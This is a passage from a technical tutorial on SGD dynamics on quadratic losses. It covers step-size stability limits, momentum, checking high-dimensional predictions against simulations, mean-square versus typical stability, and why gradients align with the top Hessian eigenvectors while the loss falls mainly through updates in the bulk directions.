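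Paquette and colleagues solved the case of Gaussian data with independent entries of equal variance. When there are half as many parameters as examples, η* is 89% of the largest stable step size, and their formulas give the following rates.

| Step size as a share of the limit | Rate per pass through the data |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.34 |
| 89% (η*) | 0.61 |
| 95% | 0.36 |
| 100% | 0 |

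The rate peaks almost exactly at η*, which is why Paquette and colleagues suggest it as a predictor of the best step size.

This advice does not apply to every spectrum. In the running example, 9,990 eigenvalues sit exactly at λ_min, so the sum in the formula is infinite and η* is zero. Noise therefore slows convergence at every step size. With a batch of one, the loss takes about 23,000 steps to fall by a factor of e at η = 0.0005, 14,800 at η = 0.0011 and 50,000 at η = 0.0018. The best step size is about 60% of the limit. Valeyre shows that it is exactly half the limit if all eigenvalues are equal.

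### SGD against full-batch momentum

Under the trace rule, SGD's steps have to be much smaller than those of gradient descent, but each one requires much less computation. Suppose the running spectrum is that of an empirical Hessian computed from n = 20,000 training examples. The step-size limit for SGD with a batch size of one is about a twentieth of the limit for gradient descent, so 20 SGD steps move the slow modes about as far as one gradient-descent step. Those 20 steps use 20 examples, while the gradient-descent step uses all 20,000, so SGD makes about 1,000 times as much progress per example.

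Full-batch momentum is a stronger competitor because the number of steps it needs grows only as √κ. In *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?*, Paquette and colleagues compare it with SGD by defining an average condition number

κ̄ = trace/(n·λ_min).

At a step size of 1/trace, SGD needs a number of passes proportional to κ̄. Full-batch momentum makes one pass per step, so it needs a number of passes proportional to √κ. The implicit-conditioning ratio compares the two:

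κ̄/√κ = trace / (n·√(λ_min·λ_max)).

A ratio κ̄/√κ below 1 favours SGD. In the running example, κ̄ is about 1 and √κ is about 32, so the ratio is about 0.03.

The ratio leaves out constant factors. For the loss to fall by a factor of e, SGD needs about 0.75 passes and optimally tuned full-batch momentum needs about 8, so SGD is about 10 times faster rather than the 30 times the ratio suggests. The ratio is also sensitive to the smallest eigenvalue. If 50 and 0.05 were the population eigenvalues instead, sampling would spread the bulk down to 0.0043 and the ratio would rise to about 0.11.

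Outliers favour SGD because they increase κ̄ much less than √κ. Adding the ten spikes to the bulk doubles the trace, and therefore κ̄, but multiplies √κ by 32. The step size and momentum of a full-batch method must suit the steepest direction, even if few directions are that steep. SGD is limited by the sum of all the eigenvalues, so a few large ones affect it less.

SGD loses its advantage over momentum when the eigenvalues are close together. For independent Gaussian entries with r = d/n below 1, the ratio is r/(1 − r). The two methods are about equal at r = 0.5, and momentum is clearly better at r = 0.9, where the ratio is 9. Paquette and colleagues calculated the ratio for several image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that SGD tended to have the advantage on them.

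### Adding momentum to SGD

Momentum barely speeds up SGD with small batches. With a momentum coefficient β, each gradient eventually moves the parameters by η/(1 − β) times its length, which also magnifies the noise. The trace rule becomes roughly η < 2B(1 − β)/trace, so at β = 0.9 the largest stable step size is ten times smaller, which cancels the gain in speed. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum in large-batch training*, derive the same dependence on B(1 − β) for eigenvalues that follow a power law. They also show that momentum allows larger batches without reducing data efficiency.

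*Trajectory of Mini-Batch Momentum* (Lee, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) determines how large the batch must be for momentum to speed up SGD. It proves that when the batch grows in proportion to the dataset, the loss of SGD with momentum approaches the solution of a discrete-time Volterra equation. The behaviour changes when the batch, as a fraction of the dataset, reaches the implicit-conditioning ratio, up to constant factors. For smaller batches, the best rate with momentum is no better than that of plain SGD. Once the batch is larger, SGD with momentum converges as fast as full-batch momentum, so increasing the batch further does not help.

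In the running example, this fraction is about 630 examples. That is √κ times plain SGD's critical batch size of 20, so momentum makes much larger batches worthwhile.

### One-hot examples

These results assume that each example has a component along many eigenvectors. Paquette and colleagues point out that SGD loses its advantage when each input is one-hot, with only one non-zero entry. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, one for each parameter, and the sizes of the entries give the running spectrum. The eigenvectors are then the parameter axes, and an SGD step on example i changes only parameter i, multiplying its error by 1 − ηnλᵢ. One pass through the data in any order gives the same result as one gradient-descent step with step size nη.

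SGD now diverges unless η < 2/(nλ_max) = 0.000004. The trace rule gives 0.002, which is 500 times too large, because each eigenvector is concentrated on a single example. Agarwala and Pennington's full definition of K still gives the correct limit because it accounts for how the eigenvectors are spread over the examples. The eigenvalues are the same as before, so the spectrum alone does not determine the stable step size or the advantage of SGD.

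## Checking the limit against a finite simulation

The formulas for the loss curve and the stable step size become exact only as the dimension grows. A problem with a few large eigenvalues can be far from that limit even with 10,000 parameters. Simulating SGD on a quadratic takes little compute, so we can measure the formulas' error directly.

### Running the check

For streaming SGD with Gaussian inputs, the procedure has four steps.

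1. Work in the basis of Hessian eigenvectors. Coordinate i of each input is then √λᵢ times an independent standard normal variable, so there is no large matrix to store. In the running example, 10,000 steps with a batch of one take seconds on a laptop.
2. At regular intervals, compute the excess loss ½ Σ λᵢcᵢ² from the current parameter error.
3. Repeat with 10 to 30 random seeds and plot every run, their average and the predicted curve together.
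4. Change the dimension while keeping each spike's share of the trace fixed, and scale the step size as 1/trace. Check whether the runs draw closer together as well as whether their average matches the prediction.

The loss on the current batch is a poor substitute for the exact excess loss. *On the variance of the Least Mean Square squared-error sample curve* (Maruo and Bermudez, 2023) studies single runs of the least-mean-squares filter, which is SGD with a batch size of one. With Gaussian noise, the squared error on one example has a standard deviation of √2 times its mean in any dimension, and the upper end of the paper's 99.7% interval is about ten times the mean. If we plotted this error, measurement noise would hide the variation between runs.

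Leaving out the part of the loss that comes from label noise also helps. In the running example with η = 0.0001, the excess is about 5% of the minimum loss, so a 20% variation in the excess would change the total by only about 1%.

*High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* includes such a check, with 30 independent runs at each of several dimensions. When the inputs had equal variance in every direction, the losses moved closer to the predicted curve as the dimension rose. *The High Line* (2024) reports the same pattern for AdaGrad-Norm, a version of SGD that sets its step size from the gradients seen so far. Both the loss and the step size approached deterministic curves. Paquette and colleagues instead compared their predictions with single runs on image data. A close match with a single run is encouraging but doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

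### The number of parameters is a poor guide

We can calculate the spread for small steps late in training, when label noise accounts for nearly all of the loss and the minibatch noise therefore has an almost constant covariance. The noise adds variance to each mode in proportion to λᵢ, and the squared error also decays at a rate proportional to λᵢ, so every mode settles at the same average squared error, ησ²/(2B). Each component of the error is the sum of many small random changes, so it is approximately Gaussian.

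The excess loss is a weighted sum of the squares of these components. Treating them as independent, its standard deviation divided by its mean is

√(2·tr H²) / tr H.

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the relative fluctuation of the excess loss is √(2/k). The quantity (tr H)²/tr H² therefore acts as an effective number of modes. In the running example, it is about 40, despite the 10,000 dimensions, and the excess loss fluctuates by about 22%. Without the ten spikes, the effective number would be 9,990 and the fluctuation 1.4%.

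The next table extends the example to other dimensions, with every bulk eigenvalue kept at 0.05. In both columns with spikes, the spikes together make up about half of the trace.

| Dimension | Bulk alone | Ten spikes whose size grows with d | Spikes of size 50 whose number grows with d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.5% | 23% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 1.4% | 22% | 22% |
| 100,000 | 0.45% | 22% | 7.1% |
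| 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 22% | 2.2% |

Keeping the spikes' combined share fixed is therefore not enough to make the test fair. If the number of spikes grows with the dimension, each one's share shrinks and the runs differ less from one another, so we can infer little about a problem with ten spikes. Collins–Woodfin and Paquette prove that the gap between SGD and the predicted curve is at most roughly 1/√d, but only for spikes of bounded size. They also describe their result as a law of large numbers that leaves out the fluctuations.

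With Gaussian inputs, we can estimate the spread of the excess loss across runs without training anything. The excess loss and the squared length of an input are both sums of squared normal variables weighted by the eigenvalues, so at small steps they have about the same relative spread. If the squared lengths vary by 22% from one example to the next, the excess loss will vary by about 22% from one run to the next. Larger steps widen the spread, because a run with an unusually high loss also receives more noise.

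Averaging over time removes much of the variation that comes from spikes. At η = 0.0001, fluctuations along a spike of 50 last about 100 steps, so averaging a single run over 10,000 steps reduces the spread from 22% to about 3%. This gives a better estimate of the average loss, but the excess loss of a model taken from a single step still has a spread of 22%.

Averaging over seeds reduces the noise slowly. With 30 seeds, a spread of 22% between runs leaves an uncertainty of 4% in the mean. The Volterra curve and the exact mode recursion differ by only about 2% in the running example, so detecting the difference by simulation would take hundreds of runs. Computing both curves and comparing them directly is easier.

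### One heavy spike

Now replace the ten spikes with a single eigenvalue of 500 and keep the bulk at 0.05. The spike still holds half of the trace, but the limiting formula now gives the wrong step size. With a batch of one, the sum that must stay below 1 has terms ηλᵢ/(2 − ηλᵢ) in the limiting formula and ηλᵢ/(2 − 2ηλᵢ) in the exact condition for Gaussian data. Write x for 500η. The bulk contributes about x/2 to either sum. The two equations become

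- limiting formula: x/(2 − x) + x/2 = 1, so x = 3 − √5 and η ≈ 0.00153
- exact condition: x/(2 − 2x) + x/2 = 1, so x = 2 − √2 and η ≈ 0.00117.

The limiting formula overestimates the largest stable step size by 30%. At η = 0.0013, it predicts that the loss will settle at about five times its minimum, but the average loss actually grows without bound. At η = 0.001, which is stable, it predicts a final loss of 2.4 times the minimum, while the exact average is four times the minimum.

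The limiting formula leaves out the noise that a mode's own error adds to that mode. For a spike with half of the trace, this is a large part of the noise it receives. A higher dimension does not shrink the gap if the spike grows with the dimension. In a million dimensions, with a spike of 50,000, both step sizes are 100 times smaller and the gap is still 30%.

Splitting the same half of the trace among more spikes closes the gap.

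| Number of spikes | Size of each | Limit from the formula | Exact limit | Spread of excess loss at small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.00153 | 0.00117 | 71% |
| 2 | 250 | 0.00175 | 0.00153 | 50% |
| 5 | 100 | 0.00190 | 0.00180 | 32% |
| 10 | 50 | 0.00195 | 0.00190 | 22% |

With ten spikes, the formula predicts the stability limit to within 3%, but the excess loss of a single run still varies by 22%. Predicting the average well therefore doesn't guarantee that individual runs will be similar. Larger batches also reduce the error in the step size. For the single spike of 500, a batch of 20 reduces the overestimate from 30% to 5%.

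### Eigenvectors concentrated on a few examples

The formulas can also fail when no eigenvalue is unusually large. On a fixed dataset, they assume that each mode receives noise from many examples. If an eigenvector is concentrated on one example, a large error on that example feeds back mostly into the same mode.

Agarwala and Pennington ran two harder versions of their simulation with 100 examples. The first used eigenvalues proportional to 1/(k² + 1) for k = 1, 2, 3, ..., with eigenvectors spread evenly over the examples. The sum over eigenvalues became less accurate, but the full noise kernel norm still predicted which step sizes would make SGD diverge.

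The other version added random positive numbers to the diagonal of the matrix of inner products between examples, which concentrated the eigenvectors. SGD then became unstable while the noise kernel norm was still well below 1, and only the exact calculation for the squared errors predicted the limit. The norm ignores correlations that matter when eigenvectors are partly concentrated.

For an eigenvector of the matrix of inner products, scaled to length 1, the sum of the fourth powers of its entries measures how concentrated it is. The sum is about 3/n if the eigenvector is spread randomly over n examples and close to 1 if it is concentrated on a single example.

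A second simulation can separate the effect of the spectrum from that of the data. It replaces the real inputs with Gaussian ones that have the same covariance, and streams new examples at every step. If this simulation follows the streaming prediction but streaming the real inputs does not, the spectrum does not cause the mismatch. For repeated data, the comparison should use the multi-pass formula. SGD on a fixed dataset is equivalent to streaming from a distribution that contains only those n examples, and Collins-Woodfin and Paquette point out that such a distribution is very far from satisfying their assumptions.

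### Rare features and heavy-tailed inputs

A rare feature can have a small eigenvalue and still make SGD unstable. Suppose one bulk direction in the running example corresponds to a feature present in one out of 100,000 examples. To have a variance of 0.05, the feature must take a value of about ±71 when it appears. At η = 0.001, a step on an example containing it multiplies the error in that direction by 1 − 0.001 × 5,000 = −4. The trace rule misses this instability because its limit is 0.002, above the step size used here.

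This feature would never appear in about 90% of simulations with 10,000 steps, and the rest would show a sudden jump. A longer run or a test that deliberately includes rare examples is more informative than a few extra seeds. Averaging over a batch of 100 would change the multiplier from −4 to 0.95 if the feature appears only once in the batch. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* found that rare tokens cause similar jumps in language models.

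Heavy-tailed inputs cause a related problem in every direction. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian, except that one in a hundred is ten times as long as the others, and all lengths are rescaled to keep the covariance the same. The minibatch noise is then about 25 times as large. With a batch of one, the exact step-size limit in the running example drops from 0.0019 to about 0.000075, although the Hessian is unchanged.

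The relevant quantity is the fourth moment of the inputs. *Tight Nonparametric Convergence Rates for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) assumes that

E[‖x‖² xxᵀ] ≤ R·H

for some constant R, where the inequality means that the difference between the two sides has no negative eigenvalues. For Gaussian inputs, R can be the trace plus twice the largest eigenvalue, or about 1,100 in the running example, so the spectrum alone is enough. For heavy-tailed inputs R can be much larger, and if the fourth moment is infinite, no positive step size keeps the average squared error finite.

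A quick test is to divide the average of ‖x‖⁴ by the square of the average of ‖x‖². For Gaussian inputs with the spectrum from the running example, the ratio is 1.05. With the occasional long inputs described above, it is about 27.

### Mean-square and typical stability

Simulations can also make SGD look more stable than it is on average. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* calls SGD mean-square stable if the expected squared distance from the minimum stays bounded for every starting point. The noise kernel norm describes this kind of stability. Lyapunov stability instead concerns the logarithm of the distance, which reflects what happens in a typical run.

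*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* gives an example in which the mean square of a parameter θ grows without limit, even though almost every run reaches zero and stays there. Each step uses one of two losses, ½θ² or (3/2)θ², with equal probability, and both have their minimum at zero. At η = 1, the step multiplies θ by 0 or −2. If θ starts at 1, it is zero after t steps unless every multiplier was −2, which has probability 2⁻ᵗ. In that case θ² is 4ᵗ, so the mean square is 2ᵗ.

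After ten steps, the mean square is 1,024. But if we simulate ten runs, there is a 99% chance that all of them will be at zero by then, in which case their average would look like perfect convergence.

We can work out the limits for other step sizes. The multipliers are 1 − η and 1 − 3η.

- The mean square shrinks if the average of their squares is below 1, which requires η < 0.8.
- Gradient descent on the average loss, whose curvature is 2, converges if η < 1.
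- A typical run converges if the product of the two multipliers is below 1 in absolute value, which requires η < 4/3.

A typical run of SGD can therefore converge at step sizes for which gradient descent diverges. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* cites a theoretical prediction of this effect. With one parameter and Gaussian inputs, typical runs converge up to about ηλ = 2.4, well above the mean-square limit of 2/3.

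The average logarithm of the multiplier in this example is a simple case of the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run rate at which the logarithm of the error changes. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) proves that SGD is stable in probability exactly when this exponent is negative. Mean-square stability implies Lyapunov stability, but not the reverse.

In *On the learning mechanism of adaptive filters*, Nascimento and Sayed (2000) found that loss curves averaged over simulated runs can fall faster than mean-square theory predicts, and can even converge when the theory predicts divergence. This happens because the rare runs that dominate the true average are usually missing from the sample. They warn that at large step sizes, a reliable average may take tens of thousands of runs.

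Label noise makes the distinction more important, because the parameter no longer stays at zero. In the example at η = 1, a multiplier of 0 resets the error to the size of the noise, and a multiplier of −2 roughly doubles it. At any given step, the chance that the error reaches 1,000 times the noise is about one in a thousand. Most steps look normal, but a long enough run will include enormous bursts. Anyone who can't tolerate such bursts needs mean-square stability.

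Lyapunov stability can also depend irregularly on step size and batch size. If SGD is mean-square stable, halving both keeps it stable. Without mean-square stability, the same change can make a typical run go from stable to unstable, so seeing this in a simulation is evidence that the original setting was not mean-square stable.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs scatter widely, and raising the dimension at fixed trace shares does not help | A few spikes hold much of the trace | Report the range of runs as well as the predicted average |
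| The average loss is above the predicted curve, or diverges below the predicted limit | One or two spikes dominate the trace | Use the exact recursion and step-size condition, or a larger batch |
| Gaussian inputs with the same covariance match the streaming prediction, but real inputs do not | The real inputs have rare features or heavy tails | Check the fourth moments and simulate with the real inputs |
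| SGD on a fixed dataset diverges with the noise kernel norm below 1 | Eigenvectors are concentrated on a few examples | Calculate the squared errors exactly, or simulate with the actual dataset |
| The loss jumps when particular examples appear | Rare features with large values | Reduce the step size, enlarge the batch or limit the size of the inputs |
| The median loss falls, but a few runs dominate the average | Typical runs are stable, but the mean square is not | Reduce the step size until the exact mean-square condition holds |

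## Working out where the gradient points and which directions lower the loss

Early measurements showed that gradients point mostly along the spike eigenvectors, the ten or so directions that seem to contain most of a network's curvature. This made it seem possible to train the network in those directions alone and ignore millions of others, but later experiments showed that moving along them does not lower the loss. A fixed quadratic with minibatch noise reproduces both results.

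### Gradients along the spike eigenvectors

Gradient alignment is the fraction of the squared gradient norm that lies in the span of the spike eigenvectors. The gradient's component along eigenvector i is λᵢcᵢ, so

A = (sum of λᵢ²cᵢ² over the spikes) / (sum of λᵢ²cᵢ² over all modes).

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured this fraction in classifiers trained with SGD, counting one spike per class. They used a small fully connected network on MNIST, and a convolutional network and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In each case, the fraction started small and quickly rose to nearly 1. After about 100 steps, the span of the top ten eigenvectors changed little, while the span of the next ten kept changing.

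For a wider range of settings, they used a measure that takes less compute, the cosine of the angle between the gradient g and Hg. Its average was between 0.86 and 0.99 in nine settings, which included random labels, the Adam optimiser and a regression task. They estimated that the cosine would be about 0.87 for a random vector in the top span. The cosine is weaker evidence than a direct measurement of A, because it equals 1 for any single eigenvector, even one from the bulk.

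To first order, a small gradient step of size η lowers the loss by η‖g‖², where g is the gradient. Gur-Ari and colleagues argued that if nearly all of g lies along the spikes, a step along that part alone should lower the loss nearly as much. They warned that repeating such steps might change the dynamics, and left the experiment for later work.

### Training with part of each update removed

In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) ran the experiment on three small networks, all with squared loss and a batch size of 50.

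| Network | Data | Step size | Spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer fully connected | 5,000 MNIST images | 0.01 | 10 |
| Three-layer convolutional | 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | 0.001 | 10 |
| Two-layer transformer | 1,000 sentences labelled by sentiment | 0.001 | 2 |

Song and colleagues trained each network with SGD until a moving average of the alignment passed 0.95. Their measure is a ratio of lengths, so 0.95 corresponds to about 0.90 of the gradient's squared norm. They then switched to one of two modified algorithms. Dom-SGD keeps only the part of each update that lies along the spikes, and Bulk-SGD keeps only the rest. Both need the top eigenvectors of the current Hessian, which the researchers recomputed at every step of Dom-SGD.

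Dom-SGD stopped lowering the loss in all three networks, and over long runs the loss rose slowly. Bulk-SGD lowered it about as fast as ordinary SGD, despite discarding most of each update. The switch came at a training accuracy of about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer, so both still had much room to improve. Dom-SGD also stopped lowering the loss with cross-entropy and in two standard image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet8.

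*Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) supports this result for a method in which several workers train separately and periodically average their parameters. Restricting the averaged updates to the spikes made training stall or diverge, while restricting them to the bulk gave results close to those of the unmodified method. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) ran Bulk-SGD from the start of training and found that it often diverged at larger step sizes. On a fixed quadratic, leaving out the spike updates can only make SGD more stable, so this divergence must come from changing curvature or outdated eigenvectors.

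Song and colleagues also found that the alignment depends on minibatch noise. When they switched the fully connected network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, alignment quickly fell to nearly zero, and switching the other way quickly brought it back to nearly 1. The loss hardly changed at either switch, and the two algorithms followed similar paths through parameter space. Smaller batches gave higher alignment with similar loss curves.

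Gur-Ari and colleagues computed their gradients on the whole training set, but this does not rule out minibatch noise as the cause. The noise had already affected the parameters at which they computed those gradients.

### Why the spikes dominate the gradient but not the loss

A mode with loss ½λc² has a squared gradient of λ²c², which is 2λ times its loss. In the running example, the same amount of loss gives 1,000 times as much squared gradient along a spike as in the bulk, so the gradient can point almost entirely along the spikes even when nearly all of the loss is in the bulk.

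With η = 0.0001, a batch size of one and no label noise, the spike modes reach their noise floor within several hundred steps. After that, they account for 2.5% of the loss but 96% of the squared gradient. Their gradient mostly corrects random displacements from the last hundred steps or so. It contains almost no information about the error in the bulk, where the loss can still be reduced.

The first-order argument fails because it leaves out minibatch noise. After 10,000 steps, the loss is about 232. To first order, the spike part of the next update lowers the loss by 0.058, but the second-order term, which includes the noise, raises it by the same amount. The bulk part lowers the loss by only 0.0023 to first order, but noise cancels less than 3% of this. Almost all of the progress therefore comes from the bulk, even though it is a much smaller part of the gradient.

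Suppose we now switch algorithms at step 10,000 and train for another 100,000 steps. The Volterra approximation gives the following average losses.

| Algorithm after the switch | Loss in spikes | Loss in bulk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (loss at the switch) | 5.8 | 226.6 | 232.4 |
| SGD | 2.2 | 85.5 | 87.7 |
| Spike updates only | 5.8 | 226.6 | 232.4 |
| Bulk updates only | 5.8 | 85.6 | 91.4 |

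Bulk updates do slightly worse than SGD because they do not change the spike error after the switch. The quadratic reproduces Dom-SGD's stall, but not the slow rise in loss that followed in the networks.

It also reproduces the effect of batch size. At the same step size, alignment in the running example falls from 0.96 with a batch size of 1 to 0.33 with 50 and 0.05 with 500. The loss curve changes much less, because even with a batch size of 1 the noise adds only a few per cent to the loss.

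Song and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with two training examples whose average loss is ½(1000x² + y²). The individual losses differ from this average by +100xy and −100xy, so the noise along x is proportional to y. At η = 0.0001, x quickly shrinks and then fluctuates around zero while y slowly decays. At the point (0.01, 0.5), near the bottom of the valley, the gradient is (10, 0.5) and points almost entirely along x, but updating x alone makes no further progress.

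The same separation helps explain the effect of momentum. In full-batch training of the fully connected network, a momentum of 0.9 raised the effective step size in the bulk from 0.01 to 0.1005, close to the 0.1 given by η/(1 − β). Along the spikes, the effective step size fell to 0.0012. Successive bulk gradients point in similar directions and add up, while those along the spikes tend to change sign and cancel. *BSFA* (2025) scales the two parts of the update separately, and reports that the spike part mainly affects stability while the bulk part lowers the loss.

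High alignment can also arise without gradient noise. When the fully connected network was trained with full-batch gradients and a step size of η = 0.1, alignment rose to nearly 1 once the top eigenvalue reached 2/η. Updates restricted to the spike directions again failed to lower the loss. *There is a Singularity in the Loss Landscape* (2022) had already reported that gradients concentrate along the top eigenvectors when training reaches the edge of stability, and that learning happens in the bulk. On a quadratic whose top eigenvalue is 2/η, each step along the steepest direction lands equally far on the other side of the minimum, so the gradient stays large but the loss in that direction does not fall. A fixed quadratic cannot explain why the top eigenvalue stays near 2/η.

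### How the step size changes alignment

Deng and colleagues worked out when alignment rises and when it falls on a quadratic with added Gaussian noise. For a group of modes, let G be the sum of λᵢ²cᵢ², which is the group's squared gradient, and let κᵢ² be the noise variance along eigenvector i. One step multiplies the group's squared gradient, on average, by

1 − 2ηa + η²b, where

- a = Σ λᵢ³cᵢ² / G
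- b = (Σ λᵢ⁴cᵢ² + Σ λᵢ²κᵢ²) / G.

Alignment rises if this factor is larger for the spikes than for the bulk, which happens when

η > η_crit = 2(a_spike − a_bulk) / (b_spike − b_bulk),

provided the denominator is positive. The critical step size depends on the current parameters, so Deng and colleagues call it adaptive. Without noise, it is 2/(50 + 0.05), or about 0.04, in the running example. Noise lowers it as the spike gradient shrinks, because b_spike then grows.

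If the bulk gradient is extremely small, b_bulk exceeds b_spike and alignment falls at any step size. Deng and colleagues prove that this happens whenever alignment is above a certain threshold. The threshold's distance from 1 is proportional to 1/m², where the eigenvalue gap m is the smallest large eigenvalue divided by the largest bulk eigenvalue.

They also derive the largest step size at which a projected update lowers the expected loss. For either group, it is

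η_loss = 2 Σ λᵢ²cᵢ² / (Σ λᵢ³cᵢ² + Σ λᵢκᵢ²),

with all sums over that group. (The paper's introduction misprints λ³ as λ⁴.) The numerator comes from the first-order decrease in the loss, and the denominator from the curvature and the noise. Between the thresholds for the spikes and the bulk, spike updates raise the loss on average and bulk updates lower it. For a large eigenvalue gap, such an interval exists at almost every level of alignment.

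These formulas describe a single step, so they also apply to sampling noise. At the switch in the table above, the thresholds are about 0.0001 for the spikes and 0.0039 for the bulk. The spike threshold matches the step size because noise and shrinking cancel in a mode at its noise floor. SGD with a constant step size therefore reaches the point where spike updates stop helping. Once the bulk reaches its noise floor, bulk updates stop helping too. Deng and colleagues likewise restrict their explanation to training that has not yet converged.

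### The two phases and the noise model

With a constant step size and a large initial error, Deng and colleagues prove that alignment first falls and later settles at a fixed level. The spikes initially shrink faster than the bulk. After they reach their noise floor, the bulk gradient continues to shrink, so the spikes' share rises again. In the late phase, every mode stays at its noise floor, a squared error of about ηκᵢ²/(2λᵢ) for small steps, so alignment settles at

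A∞ = (sum of λᵢκᵢ² over the spikes) / (sum of λᵢκᵢ² over all modes).

With isotropic noise, which has the same variance in every direction, A∞ is the spikes' share of the trace, or 0.50 in the running example. If the noise covariance is instead proportional to the Hessian, as with sampling noise late in training, A∞ is the spikes' share of the sum of squared eigenvalues, or 0.999 for the same spectrum and step size.

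The noise model also changes the course of training. In the next table, every mode starts with an error of 1, and η = 0.001. The isotropic noise has variance 1 in every direction, and the sampling noise is for a batch size of one without label noise. Each entry is computed from the average squared gradients.

| Steps | No noise | Isotropic noise | Sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
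| 10 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.997 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.997 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.997 |
| 100,000 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.997 |

With isotropic noise, the two phases are clear. Alignment falls to a minimum of about 0.01 after roughly 180 steps, then takes tens of thousands more to recover. With sampling noise, alignment barely changes because the noise is strongest at the start, when the loss is high. The two-dimensional example of Song and colleagues would not show this difference. It has only one bulk direction, so isotropic noise gives a late alignment of 0.999 there as well.

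Neither column matches the start of network training, where Gur-Ari and colleagues saw alignment rise from a small value. Alignment starts high here because every mode has the same initial error.

Deng and colleagues tested their theory in simulations with 500 dimensions, 50 large eigenvalues, a step size of 0.003 and 30,000 steps. They varied the eigenvalue gap m from 5 to 500. Alignment fell and then rose in every case. As m grew, the final alignment got closer to 1 and fluctuated less.

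Both noise models can produce this trend, so it does not distinguish between them. If the eigenvalues within each group were equal, small steps would give a final alignment of m/(m + 9) with isotropic noise and m²/(m² + 9) with noise proportional to the Hessian. At m = 20, these are 0.69 and 0.98, but both tend to 1 as m grows.

### Testing the assumptions

The simulation has one large eigenvalue for every nine in the bulk, and the theory holds this ratio fixed as the dimension grows. If the running example instead kept its ten large eigenvalues, each equal to 50, while the bulk grew to bring the total dimension to a million, the late alignment would be 0.01 with isotropic noise and 0.91 with noise proportional to the Hessian. A large eigenvalue gap therefore does not guarantee high alignment when bulk directions far outnumber those with large eigenvalues.

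Alignment is also random because there are few spikes. In the running example with isotropic noise, it would fluctuate by about 0.11 around its late value of 0.5. The limit of Deng and colleagues omits these fluctuations.

The theorem also assumes that the total noise variance stays bounded as the dimension d grows, so isotropic noise must have variance of order 1/d in each direction. If the initial squared error in each mode does not shrink too, letting d go to infinity first removes the effect of the noise at any fixed time, and alignment falls to zero as in gradient descent. The late-phase formula still holds at a fixed dimension after enough steps, but the theorem takes d to infinity first and so requires a smaller initial error. Sampling noise has a total variance of 2L times the trace, so it does not fit the assumption when the trace grows with d.

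Deng and colleagues also suggest that alignment oscillates in a narrow range near 1 when the step size exceeds its critical value, but their own late-phase formula shows that it need not. In the running example with isotropic noise, alignment settles at about 0.5, while the lower end of that range is 0.999. As the bulk gradient shrinks, the critical step size rises until it equals the actual step size, and alignment stops increasing.

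### When the spikes contain what the model has to learn

In some classification tasks, the spike directions are the ones that matter. Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2023), in *Spectral Alignment of Stochastic Gradient Descent for High-Dimensional Classification Tasks*, analyse data from k Gaussian clusters, one per class. The cluster centres are linearly independent unit vectors, and the data around each centre have the same small variance v in every direction. They train a linear classifier with one parameter vector per class in a single pass through the data, using a step size of order 1/d and a small penalty on large parameters.

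They prove that after a number of steps proportional to d, each parameter vector lies in the span of the top k eigenvectors of its block of the Hessian, up to an error of order v. Both the parameters and the eigenvectors lie close to the span of the cluster centres, which contains the best linear classifier. In a simulation with ten classes, 1,000 dimensions and v = 0.1, the alignment quickly rose to nearly 1.

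This theorem is about the parameters, whereas Gur-Ari et al. and Song et al. measured the gradient. The parameters' alignment with the class centres reflects what the classifier has learned, but in the running example noise keeps the gradient aligned with the spikes wherever the minimum is.

Gur-Ari and colleagues had illustrated their argument with a similar task. In their simplest version, the two clusters have zero variance, the Hessian has only two non-zero eigenvalues, and every other direction is exactly flat. Moving along the bulk directions then cannot lower the loss, so training along the spikes alone works. Their argument fails in a network if the bulk directions are only nearly flat and still account for much of the loss.

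Alignment of the parameters with the Hessian's outlier directions does not guarantee a good classifier. Ben Arous and colleagues also studied a two-layer network on a version of the XOR problem, in which no single linear boundary separates the classes. SGD sometimes converges to a poor solution on this task. The Hessian at that solution has fewer outlier directions than at a good one, but the parameters still align with them.

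Switching to full-batch gradients helps distinguish the two explanations, as long as the step size is well below 2/λ_max. If minibatch noise causes the alignment, the alignment should disappear soon after the switch, as it did in Song and colleagues' experiments. If training can still lower the loss along the spikes, the full-batch gradient should keep pointing along them until training has done so.

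## Testing the quadratic model on a trained network

Applying the quadratic theory to a neural network requires four assumptions that we can check separately. The spectrum should look like the one in the calculation, and the gradient noise should depend on curvature in the assumed way. Training on the local quadratic should lower the loss about as fast as training the network. The quadratic's stability limit should also be related to the step size that practitioners use.

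In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez and colleagues (July 2026) ran all of these checks except the one on noise. They trained a transformer language model on 3 billion tokens of web text. The model had 150 million parameters, not counting the layers that convert tokens to and from vectors. They used Adam with batches of 1, 64 or 1,024 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, and tuned the step size for each batch size. Training took about 2.9 million steps with the smallest batches and about 2,900 with the largest. After a warm-up, the step size fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. They saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after every tenth of training.

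### Finding eigenvalues without storing the Hessian

The Hessian of this network has nearly 30 million billion entries, far too many to store. But we can multiply it by a vector v without writing it down, using two gradients at slightly different parameters:

Hv ≈ (∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)) / 2ε.

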